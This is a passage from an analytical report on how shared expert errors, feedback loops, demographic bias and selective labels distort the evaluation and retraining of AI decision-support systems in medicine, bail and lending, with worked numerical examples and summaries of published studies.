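The assumption of independent errors is false for the three experts who share errors on 10% of cases. They are unanimous in 73.3% of cases. If their errors were independent and each expert had error rate e, they would be unanimous in a share 1 − 3e(1 − e) of cases, which equals 73.3% when e is 9.9%. The method would therefore estimate each expert's accuracy at about 90%, when it is actually 80%. It would also estimate the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong at roughly 0.1%, when it is actually 13.8%.

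Checking how well the model fits the data would not reveal a shared error. When there are three experts and the two answers are equally common, a model that assumes independent errors reproduces the pattern of answers exactly. With more experts, an evaluator might notice more unanimous cases than the model predicts, but the same excess would appear if a tenth of the cases were so easy that everyone got them right. Even with a model that allows correlated errors, the evaluator needs information besides the ratings to tell an easy case from a shared mistake.

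The method can also penalize the one expert who sees the mistake. An expert who is right in every case would disagree with a large panel on the 10% of cases where its members share an error, so the method would estimate her accuracy at about 90%, while estimating 100% for a colleague who always sided with the majority. The capability weights described in the previous section have the same weakness.

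Panels of AI systems can share an error too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, the recheck of the MedCalc answers, generally accepted a new answer when at least four of five runs of the same model agreed on it. Physicians then independently answered 50 cases where the new and original answers differed greatly. The new answers matched the physician's in 37 cases, compared with 10 for the originals. In the other 13, the model's runs had agreed with each other but not with the physician. The researchers note that if the model consistently misread a scoring rule, all five runs would repeat the mistake and the vote would not catch it. When a physician's answer exposed such a misreading, they corrected the other cases that used the same rule.

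### How a shared error becomes entrenched

So far, the shared error only distorts a score. If developers act on that score, the error can produce new evidence that seems to support it, a process called *entrenchment*. Suppose a heart-failure drug is the right choice for patients over 80, but most clinicians learned to avoid giving new drugs to patients that old.

1. **Label.** The system recommends the drug for 100 such patients. Clinicians override it for 70 of them and refer the patients to a cardiologist instead. An evaluator counts those 70 outputs as wrong.
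2. **Score.** The system scores 30% on this group. A rival version that always recommends referral would score 70%.
3. **Retraining.** The developer switches to the rival, or retrains the system on the overrides until it behaves the same way.
4. **Changed recommendations.** For the next 100 patients, clinicians see advice to refer.
5. **Changed decisions.** Left to themselves, clinicians would have started the drug for 30 of these patients. In half of those cases they now defer to the advice.
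6. **New labels.** The new log contains 85 acceptances and 15 overrides, so the advice to refer scores 85%.

Support for referral has risen from 70% to 85%, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug. An outsider reading the second log would see clinicians overwhelmingly agreeing with the system, and the next round of training will start from these labels.

The fifth step is the least certain. The experiments described earlier found teachers who deferred too much to an AI and radiologists who gave it too little weight. If experts mostly ignore the AI's advice, the second log would look much like the first, and the error would persist without growing.

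Medicine had loops of this kind before it had AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulations to study how research and diagnosis can distort each other. Researchers learn about a disease from diagnosed patients, and doctors then use the research to diagnose new patients. If doctors believe that a disease nearly always causes a rash, for example, they will find it mainly in people with rashes, and a study of diagnosed patients will confirm the belief. An AI system trained on expert decisions can speed up this loop and spread it to every clinic that uses the software.

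### Amplification bias

Singh and colleagues recognize that their method can strengthen a shared error, a problem they call *amplification bias*. The method gives the most weight to the most capable clinicians, who may have trained in the same region or absorbed the same organizational culture. If they share a mistake, the model will learn it faster than if every clinician counted equally.

In the previous section's worked example, the capable 30% of clinicians correctly chose the drug, and enough extra weight let their choice outweigh that of the 70% who referred the patient. If referral is actually right and the capable 30% prescribe the drug out of habit, the same weights produce the same result, and the model learns the wrong answer even though most of the clinicians were correct. With equal weights, it would have learned to refer the patient.

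Capability weighting therefore helps only if skilled clinicians are right about the particular decision, and the weights can't show whether they are. Singh and colleagues say that detecting amplification bias requires comparing the model with something external, such as guidelines, other hospitals or patient outcomes.

### When the system stops making a recommendation

A wrong belief is easiest to correct while people still sometimes act against it. In the example above, 30 of the first 100 patients received the drug, and their progress might eventually have shown that it worked. Singh and colleagues describe a *no-self-correction problem*, in which the software stops showing a recommendation once the model ranks it low enough. Clinicians can then neither accept nor override the recommendation, so the log contains nothing that could show that it was right.

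Their example is an organization that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override advice to refer, so the system gives that advice less often and no longer flags the few patients who need a specialist. When those patients get worse, their records show a general decline in health, with nothing to connect it to the missing referral.

Suppose the system used to recommend referral for 50 patients a month and clinicians refused 35 times. If it stops making these recommendations, the 35 overrides disappear and the dashboard improves, so the hospital might not notice that the system no longer flags the 15 patients a month whose clinicians would have agreed to refer them. Singh and colleagues point out that all the usual signs look good in this situation: the model is consistent with itself, the override rate is low and the capability estimates have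 settled.

This conflicts with a more hopeful expectation in the same paper, that as recommendations improve, the remaining overrides will concentrate on the system's real blind spots and so become more informative. That could happen if the override rate fell because the advice had improved. But if it fell because the system had stopped giving unpopular advice, the most important blind spots would produce no overrides. Singh and colleagues suggest tracking recommendations that the system has stopped making and occasionally showing some low-ranked ones.

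*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) gives a more general reason to doubt that experts will correct the system once they rely on it. It simulated 1,000 agents in a world where the best way to behave occasionally changed. Agents could investigate, which carried a penalty and sometimes failed, or copy other agents or an AI without penalty. The AI learned from the whole population. In the long run, about 58% of agents behaved in the best way, the same share as when everyone had to investigate alone. Because agents could copy, fewer investigated, and the AI had less new information to pass on. Collins and colleagues stress that the model is highly abstract, and it contains no experts or override logs. But clinicians who stop making their own assessments would leave a system trained on overrides short of new information in much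 the same way.

### Simulations with hospital data

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) ran an early quantitative study of such feedback loops in medicine. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They were concerned that a doctor who trusted a false prediction of death might switch a patient from treatment to palliative care. If the patient then died, the false prediction would look correct in the records.

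In the simulation, whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the label changed to "died" with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. False predictions of survival changed no labels, because the researchers assumed those patients would receive treatment and die anyway. The researchers then updated the model on the altered labels and repeated the process with new patients.

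The first model had a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it predicted death for one in five survivors. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, it would make 180 false predictions of death. If doctors trusted every one, the next model would train on 280 deaths instead of 100. If doctors acted on a tenth of them, it would train on 118.

With full trust, the false positive rate on untouched test data kept rising over successive updates. After each update, the researchers reset the model's threshold to return the rate to its target, but the data they had to use included the altered labels, so the correction fell short. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of model quality, hardly changed. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order while predicting death for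 more and more survivors, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

Adam and colleagues also replayed the records year by year. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but with feedback the updated model did worse. Retraining on all past data slowed the damage because the original labels diluted the altered ones. Retraining on only the latest year was among the worst ways to update, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in record-keeping.

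Full trust is an extreme assumption, and so is death after every trusted false prediction. The damage was much smaller when the simulated doctors were skeptical. Adam and colleagues therefore recommended teaching clinicians about a model's limits, and they tested ways to discard labels that the model might have altered. They rejected randomly varying the model's advice to gather fresh evidence, because doctors would lose trust in a system that treated similar patients differently. Singh and colleagues' proposal to occasionally show low-ranked recommendations could face the same objection.

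Later work found that even correct predictions can make future labels less reliable. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarizes a simulation study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. If a model warns of sepsis and doctors prevent it, the records show a patient with alarming signs who did well. A model retrained on those records learns to underestimate how alarming those signs are. Retraining can thus improve a model at first and later make it worse. The problem can also affect models that predict death, because preventing sepsis prevents some deaths and so changes the data those models use.

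These studies concern patient outcomes, which many people regard as the objective alternative to expert judgment. Override logs are more exposed to feedback from a model's advice. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, a prediction could alter a label only if it changed a patient's treatment and the new treatment changed the outcome. When the label is the expert's own decision, the advice can alter it just by influencing the expert.

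### What models learn from faulty labels

The MedCalc recheck tested how much wrong labels matter once a developer trains on them. In this benchmark, models calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. To produce the original answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts and scripts did the arithmetic. Many of the mistakes in those answers were systematic. For example, one script counted an item twice when calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

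The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer that counts as correct. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Everything else was identical, including the 4,593 training cases. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 cases that physicians had worked out. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%.

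Training on even the faulty labels raised the model's accuracy by about 10 points. But the 50 cases exaggerate the gap because the two sets of labels differed greatly on them. Only one physician answered each case. On 887 test cases, the gap between the two copies was 8.7 points, but the researchers graded both mostly against the recomputed labels, which favors the copy trained on labels of that kind. On other medical tests, the gap was about one point.

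The original labels also distorted the scores of much stronger models. Four leading systems scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against those labels and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Some of that increase could come from a new shared error, because a language model produced most of the corrected labels and the tested systems may misread the same rules that it did. The physicians' 50 answers suggest that most of the correction was real, but they cover a small part of the test.

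None of these labels came from expert overrides, so the experiment can't show how much damage overrides would do. But it isolates one step in the entrenchment loop, because the model and the cases stayed the same and changing the labels changed the level of skill.

### Whether to keep disagreement in the labels

If consensus can hide a mistake, one response is to stop reducing experts' answers to a single label. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labeling published between 2020 and 2025. They say developers wrongly treat people as noisy sensors that all measure the same thing, and so dismiss real differences in perspective as error. Majority voting then discards minority views. Developers who want higher agreement statistics also have a reason to discard dissent, because the easiest way to raise those statistics is to drop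 the raters or labels that stand out.

One study in the review let developers choose the makeup of a simulated jury that judged whether online comments were toxic. Changing the jury's makeup changed 14% of the verdicts. The review also reports that academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts. No panel of professionals would have caught this error, but the intended readers could have corrected it.

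The case for consensus is strongest when the question has a factual answer. If 70% of clinicians think a drug would harm a patient's kidneys and 30% think it wouldn't, one group is wrong. A majority vote at least removes most independent mistakes. Treating every answer as equally valid would keep mistakes, such as misread charts, along with the insights.

Kraus and Kroll take a middle position, placing labeling tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, have an observable answer, so disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. Tasks at the other end, such as identifying sexist language, draw on personal beliefs and experience, and disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure. For tasks in between, such as describing an ambiguous picture, good instructions settle most but not all cases.

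This scale resolves much of the dispute, since many of Munir and colleagues' examples concern judgments about toxicity, safety and culture. Expert overrides fit it less well. Whether a drug would keep a particular patient out of hospital is a question of fact, but nobody can look up the answer when the clinician decides. Disagreement may mean that someone made a mistake, or that one clinician knows something the others don't. Averaging the answers discards what that clinician knows, and treating every answer as a valid perspective avoids the question of who was right.

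Munir and colleagues favor having experts discuss their reasons. They cite research on hate speech in conflict zones, where labelers disagreed in up to 71% of cases and local experts needed to talk through the context. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one person knew, but it can also spread an error, as when the "nurse" in the intensive care simulation talked two junior doctors into accepting unsafe doses. Recording each expert's answer before the discussion lets reviewers see how the answers changed.

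Evaluators who store every expert's answer can still calculate a majority label later, but they can't recover the individual answers if they store only the label. A lone dissent may be the only sign of an error the other experts share, and evaluators can send such cases for further investigation. If every expert makes the same mistake, however, there is no dissent to investigate, and the individual answers are as wrong as the majority label.

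## Demographic bias and practice habits in expert labels

When experts share an error about one group of people, their overrides can make a fair system look unfair to that group, or an unfair one look fair. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations for each of two patient groups, A and B, and 10% are wrong in each group. Experts override 60% of the wrong recommendations in both groups, but they also override 5% of the correct ones for group A and 15% for group B, perhaps because they doubt what patients in group B say about their symptoms.

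The earlier formula gives override rates of 10.5% for group A and 19.5% for group B. The system looks almost twice as bad for group B, although it is equally accurate for both groups. Real errors account for 57% of the overrides in group A and 31% in group B.

The same bias can also hide errors. Suppose the system learned the experts' belief about group B from their past decisions. In that group, it makes 100 ordinary errors and 100 that the experts would also have made. The experts catch 60 of the ordinary errors but only 5 of the shared ones, and they override 5% of the 800 correct recommendations.

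| Case | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 40 |
| Group B, accurate system | 100 | 60 | 135 | 19.5% | 40 |
| Group B, system that shares the experts' bias | 200 | 65 | 40 | 10.5% | 135 |

The biased system is wrong twice as often for group B as for group A, but the override rates are identical. If the developer corrected the 100 shared errors, the experts would reject 95 of the corrected recommendations because they contradict the experts' belief. The override rate for group B would rise from 10.5% to 19.5%, so the correction would look like a failure on a dashboard.

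An evaluator can recover the true error rates only by measuring override sensitivity and the false override rate separately for each group. Applying group A's values to group B gives an estimated error rate of 26% for the accurate system and 10% for the biased one. The true rates are 10% and 20%, so the evaluator would prefer the biased system.

### A grading scale that misses painful damage

Experts can introduce this kind of bias even when they apply a scale correctly, if the scale was developed on a different population. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago from work on white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much worse knee pain than white patients, and most of the gap remains among patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress,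 or the scale might not capture damage inside the knee that is more common in Black patients.

Researchers separated these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. They used X-rays from 4,172 people and kept 1,295 of those people out of training to test the network. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%.

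The network had no information about stress, work or income, so it could only have used what was visible in the X-ray. Its scores predicted pain better than the grades did even within each racial group, which it could not have done just by recognizing a patient's race from the image. Some of the pain that the grades don't account for therefore seems to have a physical cause that the scale doesn't measure.

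The radiologists may have applied the scale perfectly, so agreement between them would not have protected against bias in the grades. An evaluator who used the grades as the reference standard would have marked the network wrong wherever it found painful damage that the scale leaves out.

The choice of label affected which patients would be considered for surgery. Under a rule that considers surgery for knees with severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. When the researchers replaced the grade with the network's score and kept the total number of severe knees the same, the share rose to 22%. The study can't show that these patients would benefit from an operation. The researchers also couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

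The racial makeup of the training data mattered as well as the choice of label. A network trained on the same kind of pain reports, but with every Black patient removed, explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

The knee study had a label that radiologists did not produce. Without such a label, researchers can find a difference between groups but may be unable to say where it comes from. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays totaling 707,626 images. For each patient group, they calculated the underdiagnosis rate, the share of images with a recorded disease that the model classified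 as "no finding".

In the collection with the most information about patients, the models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The models also produced fewer false alarms for these patients, whereas a general loss of accuracy should have produced more. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore concluded that the models were selectively missing disease.

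The pattern did not hold in an image collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the models underdiagnosed men and people over 80 most. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its institutes are studying, and the test set had just 37 healthy images from people over 80.

Software extracted all the labels from radiologists' existing clinical reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups, so the labels may contain the bias that the models then amplify.

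Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that this makes the results very hard to interpret. The researchers had split each collection at random into training and test images, so the test labels had the same faults as the training labels. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 women in a group are ill, but the radiologists' reports mention disease in only 150 of the 200.

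| Model | Women it calls ill | Underdiagnosis measured against the reports | True underdiagnosis | Apparent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reports | 150 | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| Right every time | 200 | 0% | 0% | 50 |

The model that copies the radiologists' mistakes gets a perfect score, while the accurate model seems to have raised 50 false alarms.

A model that perfectly copied the radiologists' labels would show no gap when tested on labels with the same bias, so copying alone can't explain the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured. The models may have exaggerated the radiologists' bias, but Bernhardt and colleagues point to the more ordinary possibility that some groups in the data are healthier than others. In one of the collections, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 were labeled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40.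 Among the younger women, the rate was highest for Black women.

A model trained on such data learns to predict healthy lungs more often for young women. If it applies a single cutoff to everyone, it will miss more of the young women who are ill and raise fewer false alarms about healthy ones, which is the pattern that looked like selective underdiagnosis. A developer can correct for differences in how common disease is by adjusting cutoffs or reweighting the training data, but if biased labels are the cause, someone has to examine the images again.

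Bernhardt and colleagues say that the objection does not show the models were fair. A patient whose disease the software misses is no better off if a cutoff caused the miss. The labels are also noisy. When radiologists checked a sample from one collection, the automatic "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76. F1 combines missed and false labels, and equals 1 when there are none.

More recent models show similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model on one of the same collections and found that its underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. That collection's labels come from radiology reports, so the same objection applies to this result.

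### Judges who override differently by race

In Kentucky's courts, judges' overrides differed by race. Judges already had a risk score for each defendant when a June 2011 policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone with a low or moderate score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the policy recommended nothing new. For cases near the cutoff, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a bad result if they followed official advice, so even accepting a recommendation may reflect a judge's concern about liability.

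An earlier Albright paper on the same policy, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The Intercept (2020) quotes Megan Stevenson, who also studied the policy, as saying that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

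Suppose judges override the tool's recommendation and require money bail for 30% of moderate-risk white defendants and 40% of moderate-risk Black defendants. An evaluator who counts each override as an error by the tool would conclude that it underestimates the risk of Black defendants. A developer who retrained the tool on these overrides would raise Black defendants' scores. Judges would then see the higher scores as a statistical finding, even though they came from the judges' own habits.

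Judges treated defendants with equal scores differently, but this comparison alone can't show that the judges were wrong, because judges know things that the score leaves out. According to The Intercept, Kentucky's tool rates people without a permanent address as high risk, but a manager at the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail, says her homeless clients return to court when the organization helps them. A judge who knows about that help has a good reason to override the score.

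*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses a stricter test. It compares a judge's release rates for white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning the likelihood of missing court or being arrested again if released. The law allows bail judges to consider little else, so information unrelated to misconduct can't justify a difference in those rates.

This definition also covers judges who never think about race. A judge might detain everyone with an out-of-state address. If such an address doesn't predict misconduct and Black defendants are more likely to have one, the rule discriminates under this definition. Applying the definition runs into the selective labels problem, so the study has to estimate misconduct potential from differences between judges.

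### When overrides reduce a disparity

Experts' overrides can also counteract a system's bias. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions about which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. If the workers had followed the algorithm alone, the investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20%. The workers' decisions reduced the difference to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

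Careless overriding can also reduce a disparity, so a smaller disparity does not prove that decisions improved. Suppose an algorithm recommends investigating 70% of reports about Black children and 50% of reports about white children, and workers reverse a quarter of its recommendations at random. The rate for Black children falls to 60% and the rate for white children stays at 50%, which halves the gap.

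Carelessness is an unlikely explanation here. The workers' own account suggests they were careful, though people often describe their decisions as more careful than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that workers at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when a software fault had made it wrong. Neither piece of evidence shows that the additional overrides for Black families were correct. But an evaluator who discarded these overrides because experts are biased would have lost the only data that showed the algorithm's disparity.

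### Habits in testing for heart attacks

Experts also share errors that have little to do with a patient's demographic group, because they learned the same rules of thumb. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for such errors in 246,265 emergency department visits at a leading US hospital. They trained a model to predict whether testing a patient for a blocked artery would lead to treatment, such as a stent, a tube that holds the artery open. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the data contain no overrides, but the study shows how often a doctor's disagreement with the model would have been a mistake.

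Many of the tests were wasted. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. All of these patients had been tested, so their results were known. If the doctors had known something that made the low-risk patients worth testing, more of those patients should have needed treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for good value.

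Doctors also tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk fifth. This was harder to call a mistake because doctors could see how patients looked and what their heart tracings (ECGs) showed, while the model could not. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would uncover 2,738 more cases, about ten times as many as the doctors had found in the same data, which the researchers thought implausible. When they added ECG data for patients who had it, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, so the doctors did have useful information that the model lacked.

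An evaluator who trusted the model would therefore have counted many of the doctors' sound decisions as mistakes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead considered the good reasons a doctor might have had and checked each one against patient outcomes.

| Possible good reason for not testing | How they checked it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor could tell that the risk was low | Followed untested patients for 30 days | In the riskiest group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died; guidelines call for considering a test at 2% |
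| The patient was too frail for treatment | Looked only at patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap test for anyone with a suspected heart problem | The rate among high-risk patients was still 4.3% |
| A test would not have helped | Compared patients who happened to arrive during shifts that tested more or less | High-risk patients on the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year |

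The 15.6% rate applies to only 0.15% of untested patients, but rates were clearly above the 2% guideline in a group about 46 times larger. The comparison of shifts is the most direct evidence because patients' arrival times have little to do with their health, but it provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. Most of the other results held in a national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits, although those records are less detailed and did not allow a comparison of shifts.

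The errors were systematic. A simple model with 49 variables best predicted the doctors' testing decisions, but predicting the patients' actual risk required 224 variables. The doctors used those 49 variables fairly well and neglected the rest. They also gave too much weight to textbook symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to have a test than other patients with the same predicted risk.

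Doctors also tested women and older patients somewhat more than their risk justified, and Hispanic patients somewhat less, though this demographic pattern was smaller.

If this hospital had shown doctors the model's recommendations and logged their overrides as model errors, the model's best advice would have been logged as errors. Suppose the model recommends testing a patient who has nausea and a worrying combination of old lab results, and the doctor rejects the recommendation because the patient has no chest pain. A system retrained on many such overrides would learn to recommend testing only when patients have chest pain. A system limited to the doctors' 49 variables would be overridden less often but would miss more heart attacks.

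More experienced doctors matched their heart-attack tests more closely to patients' risk, but the bail judges' years of service did not predict how well they overrode. The heart-attack result is only a correlation, and experienced doctors may have worked different shifts or seen different patients. It still gives some support to weighting overrides by experience in medical testing decisions like these, but the bail result shows that the same weights can't be assumed to work for other kinds of decisions.

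### Radiologists' skill and their thresholds

Two experts can also disagree because they weigh mistakes differently. One radiologist may diagnose pneumonia on slight evidence because she worries about missing a case, while another may require stronger evidence to spare patients unnecessary antibiotics. Neither is making an error, and an evaluator who marks an output wrong because the first radiologist rejected it is scoring the system on her threshold. But a high rate of diagnosis may also come from poor skill. The table compares three invented radiologists who each read 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia.

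| Radiologist | Cases found | False alarms | Total diagnoses | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, cautious | 90 | 45 | 135 | 10 |
| Skilled, strict | 75 | 15 | 90 | 25 |
| Less skilled, cautious | 80 | 120 | 200 | 20 |

The two skilled radiologists differ only in their threshold, so the one who makes more diagnoses misses fewer cases. The less skilled radiologist makes the most diagnoses but misses twice as many cases as the skilled radiologist who is equally cautious. A lower threshold can't explain the extra misses, because it should catch more cases.

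In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) separated radiologists' skill from their preferences. Hospitals assigned X-rays to radiologists nearly at random, so each radiologist had a similar mix of patients, and differences in their diagnoses must have come mostly from the radiologists. The researchers compared how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia with how many cases each one missed. According to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where two of them are senior fellows, they analyzed more than 4 million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

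A radiologist's skill also affects her threshold for diagnosis. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, radiologists know that they read images imperfectly. A radiologist who finds X-rays hard to read, and who considers a missed case worse than a false alarm, will sensibly lower her threshold to compensate. She would diagnose less often if she could read the images better, even though her frequent diagnoses look like the result of a cautious attitude.

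An override log would show her often rejecting a system's verdict of "no pneumonia". A method that reads overrides as preferences would conclude that experts want a more cautious system and train it to produce more false alarms. Telling her to be less cautious would not help, because she would then miss more cases. Better training, or a system that helps her interpret difficult images, would reduce both kinds of error.

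### Referrals that pay

Payment can create a habit unrelated to skill or the patient. In the heart-failure example from Singh and colleagues, referring the patient to a cardiologist makes financial sense under *fee-for-service* payment, where insurers pay for each visit or procedure. The referral produces more visits to bill for, the clinician avoids blame if the drug causes harm, and nobody loses money if treatment starts weeks late. If the organization's income depends on how quickly patients improve, the incentive is not to refer.

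For this reason, Singh and colleagues made the rewards in their model depend partly on the payment contract, and they say the right action combines clinical value with economic context. This would help an analyst explain why clinicians with similar patients decide differently. But it is a questionable definition of a correct recommendation, because the drug has the same effect on a patient's heart under either contract. A model fitted to fee-for-service data would assign referral the higher value under that contract and recommend it. Clinicians would then override the model less often, but patients would still wait weeks for the drug.

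Singh and colleagues recognize this danger and argue that a system can learn what is good for patients only where payment rewards good outcomes, which is the market their company serves. But paying for outcomes can also shape practice habits. A clinic that earns a bonus for keeping patients out of hospital this year has little reason to recommend a costly treatment whose benefits come in five years, and it may hesitate to admit a patient who needs hospital care.

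Payment does not explain every habit either. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that if doctors judged risk correctly but earned money from each test, they would test too many low-risk patients but would never leave high-risk ones untested. Doctors at the hospital did both, so they must also have misjudged the risk. Paying them less for tests would probably have left more high-risk patients untested. On shifts that tested less, doctors ordered fewer wasteful tests, but the share of high-risk patients tested also fell from 32.3% to 5.8%.

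Singh and colleagues make an argument about payment but offer no data that separates its effect from that of clinical judgment. A change of contract would allow a test much like Albright's comparison in Kentucky. Suppose a clinic moves from fee-for-service to payment for outcomes and its clinicians' refusals of the drug fall from 40% to 25%, while refusals stay at 40% at a similar clinic whose contract doesn't change. Payment would then probably explain about 15 of every 40 refusals under the old contract. The other 25 could still include mistakes, and some of the 15 patients who now receive the drug might have been better off without it.

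## Checking overrides against evidence the experts did not produce

A change of contract can suggest how many refusals were due to payment, but not which patients needed the drug. Determining that requires evidence that does not come from the clinicians who refused the drug. The two main sources are patients' later outcomes and a separate panel of experts. Outcomes are often missing for the disputed cases, and a panel may make the same mistakes as the first experts.

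### Outcomes that exist for only one choice

A system might advise emergency doctors on whether to test patients for a blocked artery. If a doctor sends a patient home untested, that patient has no test result.

| AI recommends | Doctor decides | Test result | What the evaluator learns about the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | Known | Whether the test was worth doing |
| Test | Send home (override) | None | Nothing directly |
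| No test | Test (override) | Known | Whether the AI would have missed a blockage |
| No test | Send home | None | Nothing directly |

The evaluator can check the override in the third row but not the one in the second. This is the problem of selective labels, which came up earlier with jailed defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it at a company he advised that made very small loans. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could use repayment records to check who was right. It had no such record if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because the loan was never made.

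In bail cases, whether an outcome is missing depends on the defendant's ability to pay as well as the judge's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail at an amount the defendant can't raise, so the defendant stays in jail. An evaluator who assumes the judge thought every jailed defendant too risky to release will misread some cases.

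A model that learns only from cases with known outcomes can become unjustifiably confident. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker multiplies one feature of each case, x, by a weight and accepts the case if the result is zero or more. With any positive weight, only cases with x = 1 are accepted, and they all have the same outcome. The weight that best fits the accepted cases is then the largest one allowed. The outcomes of the rejected cases might have contradicted the model, but they never enter the data.

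### Comparing strict and lenient experts

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and proposed a remedy called *contraction*. The method relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others, which makes more of their outcomes visible. For example, if a bank randomly assigns 1,000 loan applications to each of two officers, the more lenient one will approve more loans, so the bank will have repayment records for more of that officer's applicants.

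1. The lenient officer approves 800 applicants, of whom 80 default. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 48 default.
2. The evaluator ranks the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by the AI's risk score.
3. The evaluator removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if the AI had refused them. Of the 80 who defaulted, 44 are in this group.
4. The other 600 include 36 who defaulted, compared with 48 for the strict officer.

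With the same number of approvals, the AI's choices lead to 12 fewer defaults. The strict officer may have based refusals on information the bank never recorded, such as how an applicant behaved in the interview. The comparison still holds because the evaluator never has to guess whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Contraction requires the two officers to receive similar applicants. It also can't show what would happen if the AI approved 900 people, because nobody approved that many. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this limit in their bail study by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, which requires assuming the shape of the trend. Contraction is also less accurate if the AI would have approved many of the 200 people whom the lenient officer refused, or if that officer handled only a few cases.

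Contraction compares whole sets of decisions, so it can show that a strict officer's refusals were worse than the AI's on average, but it can't label any single refusal as a mistake.

### Adjusting for what is in the record

Another remedy is to use cases with known outcomes to represent similar cases whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose 100 patients have nearly identical records, and doctors test 10 of them and find blocked arteries in two. If each tested patient represents ten, an estimated 20 of the 100 have blocked arteries.

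But the doctors may have picked those 10 patients because they looked pale and sweaty, signs the record doesn't mention. If only three of the other 90 have a blockage, the true total is five, and the estimate is four times too high. An evaluator who used that estimate would conclude that the doctors had wrongly overridden many recommendations to test.

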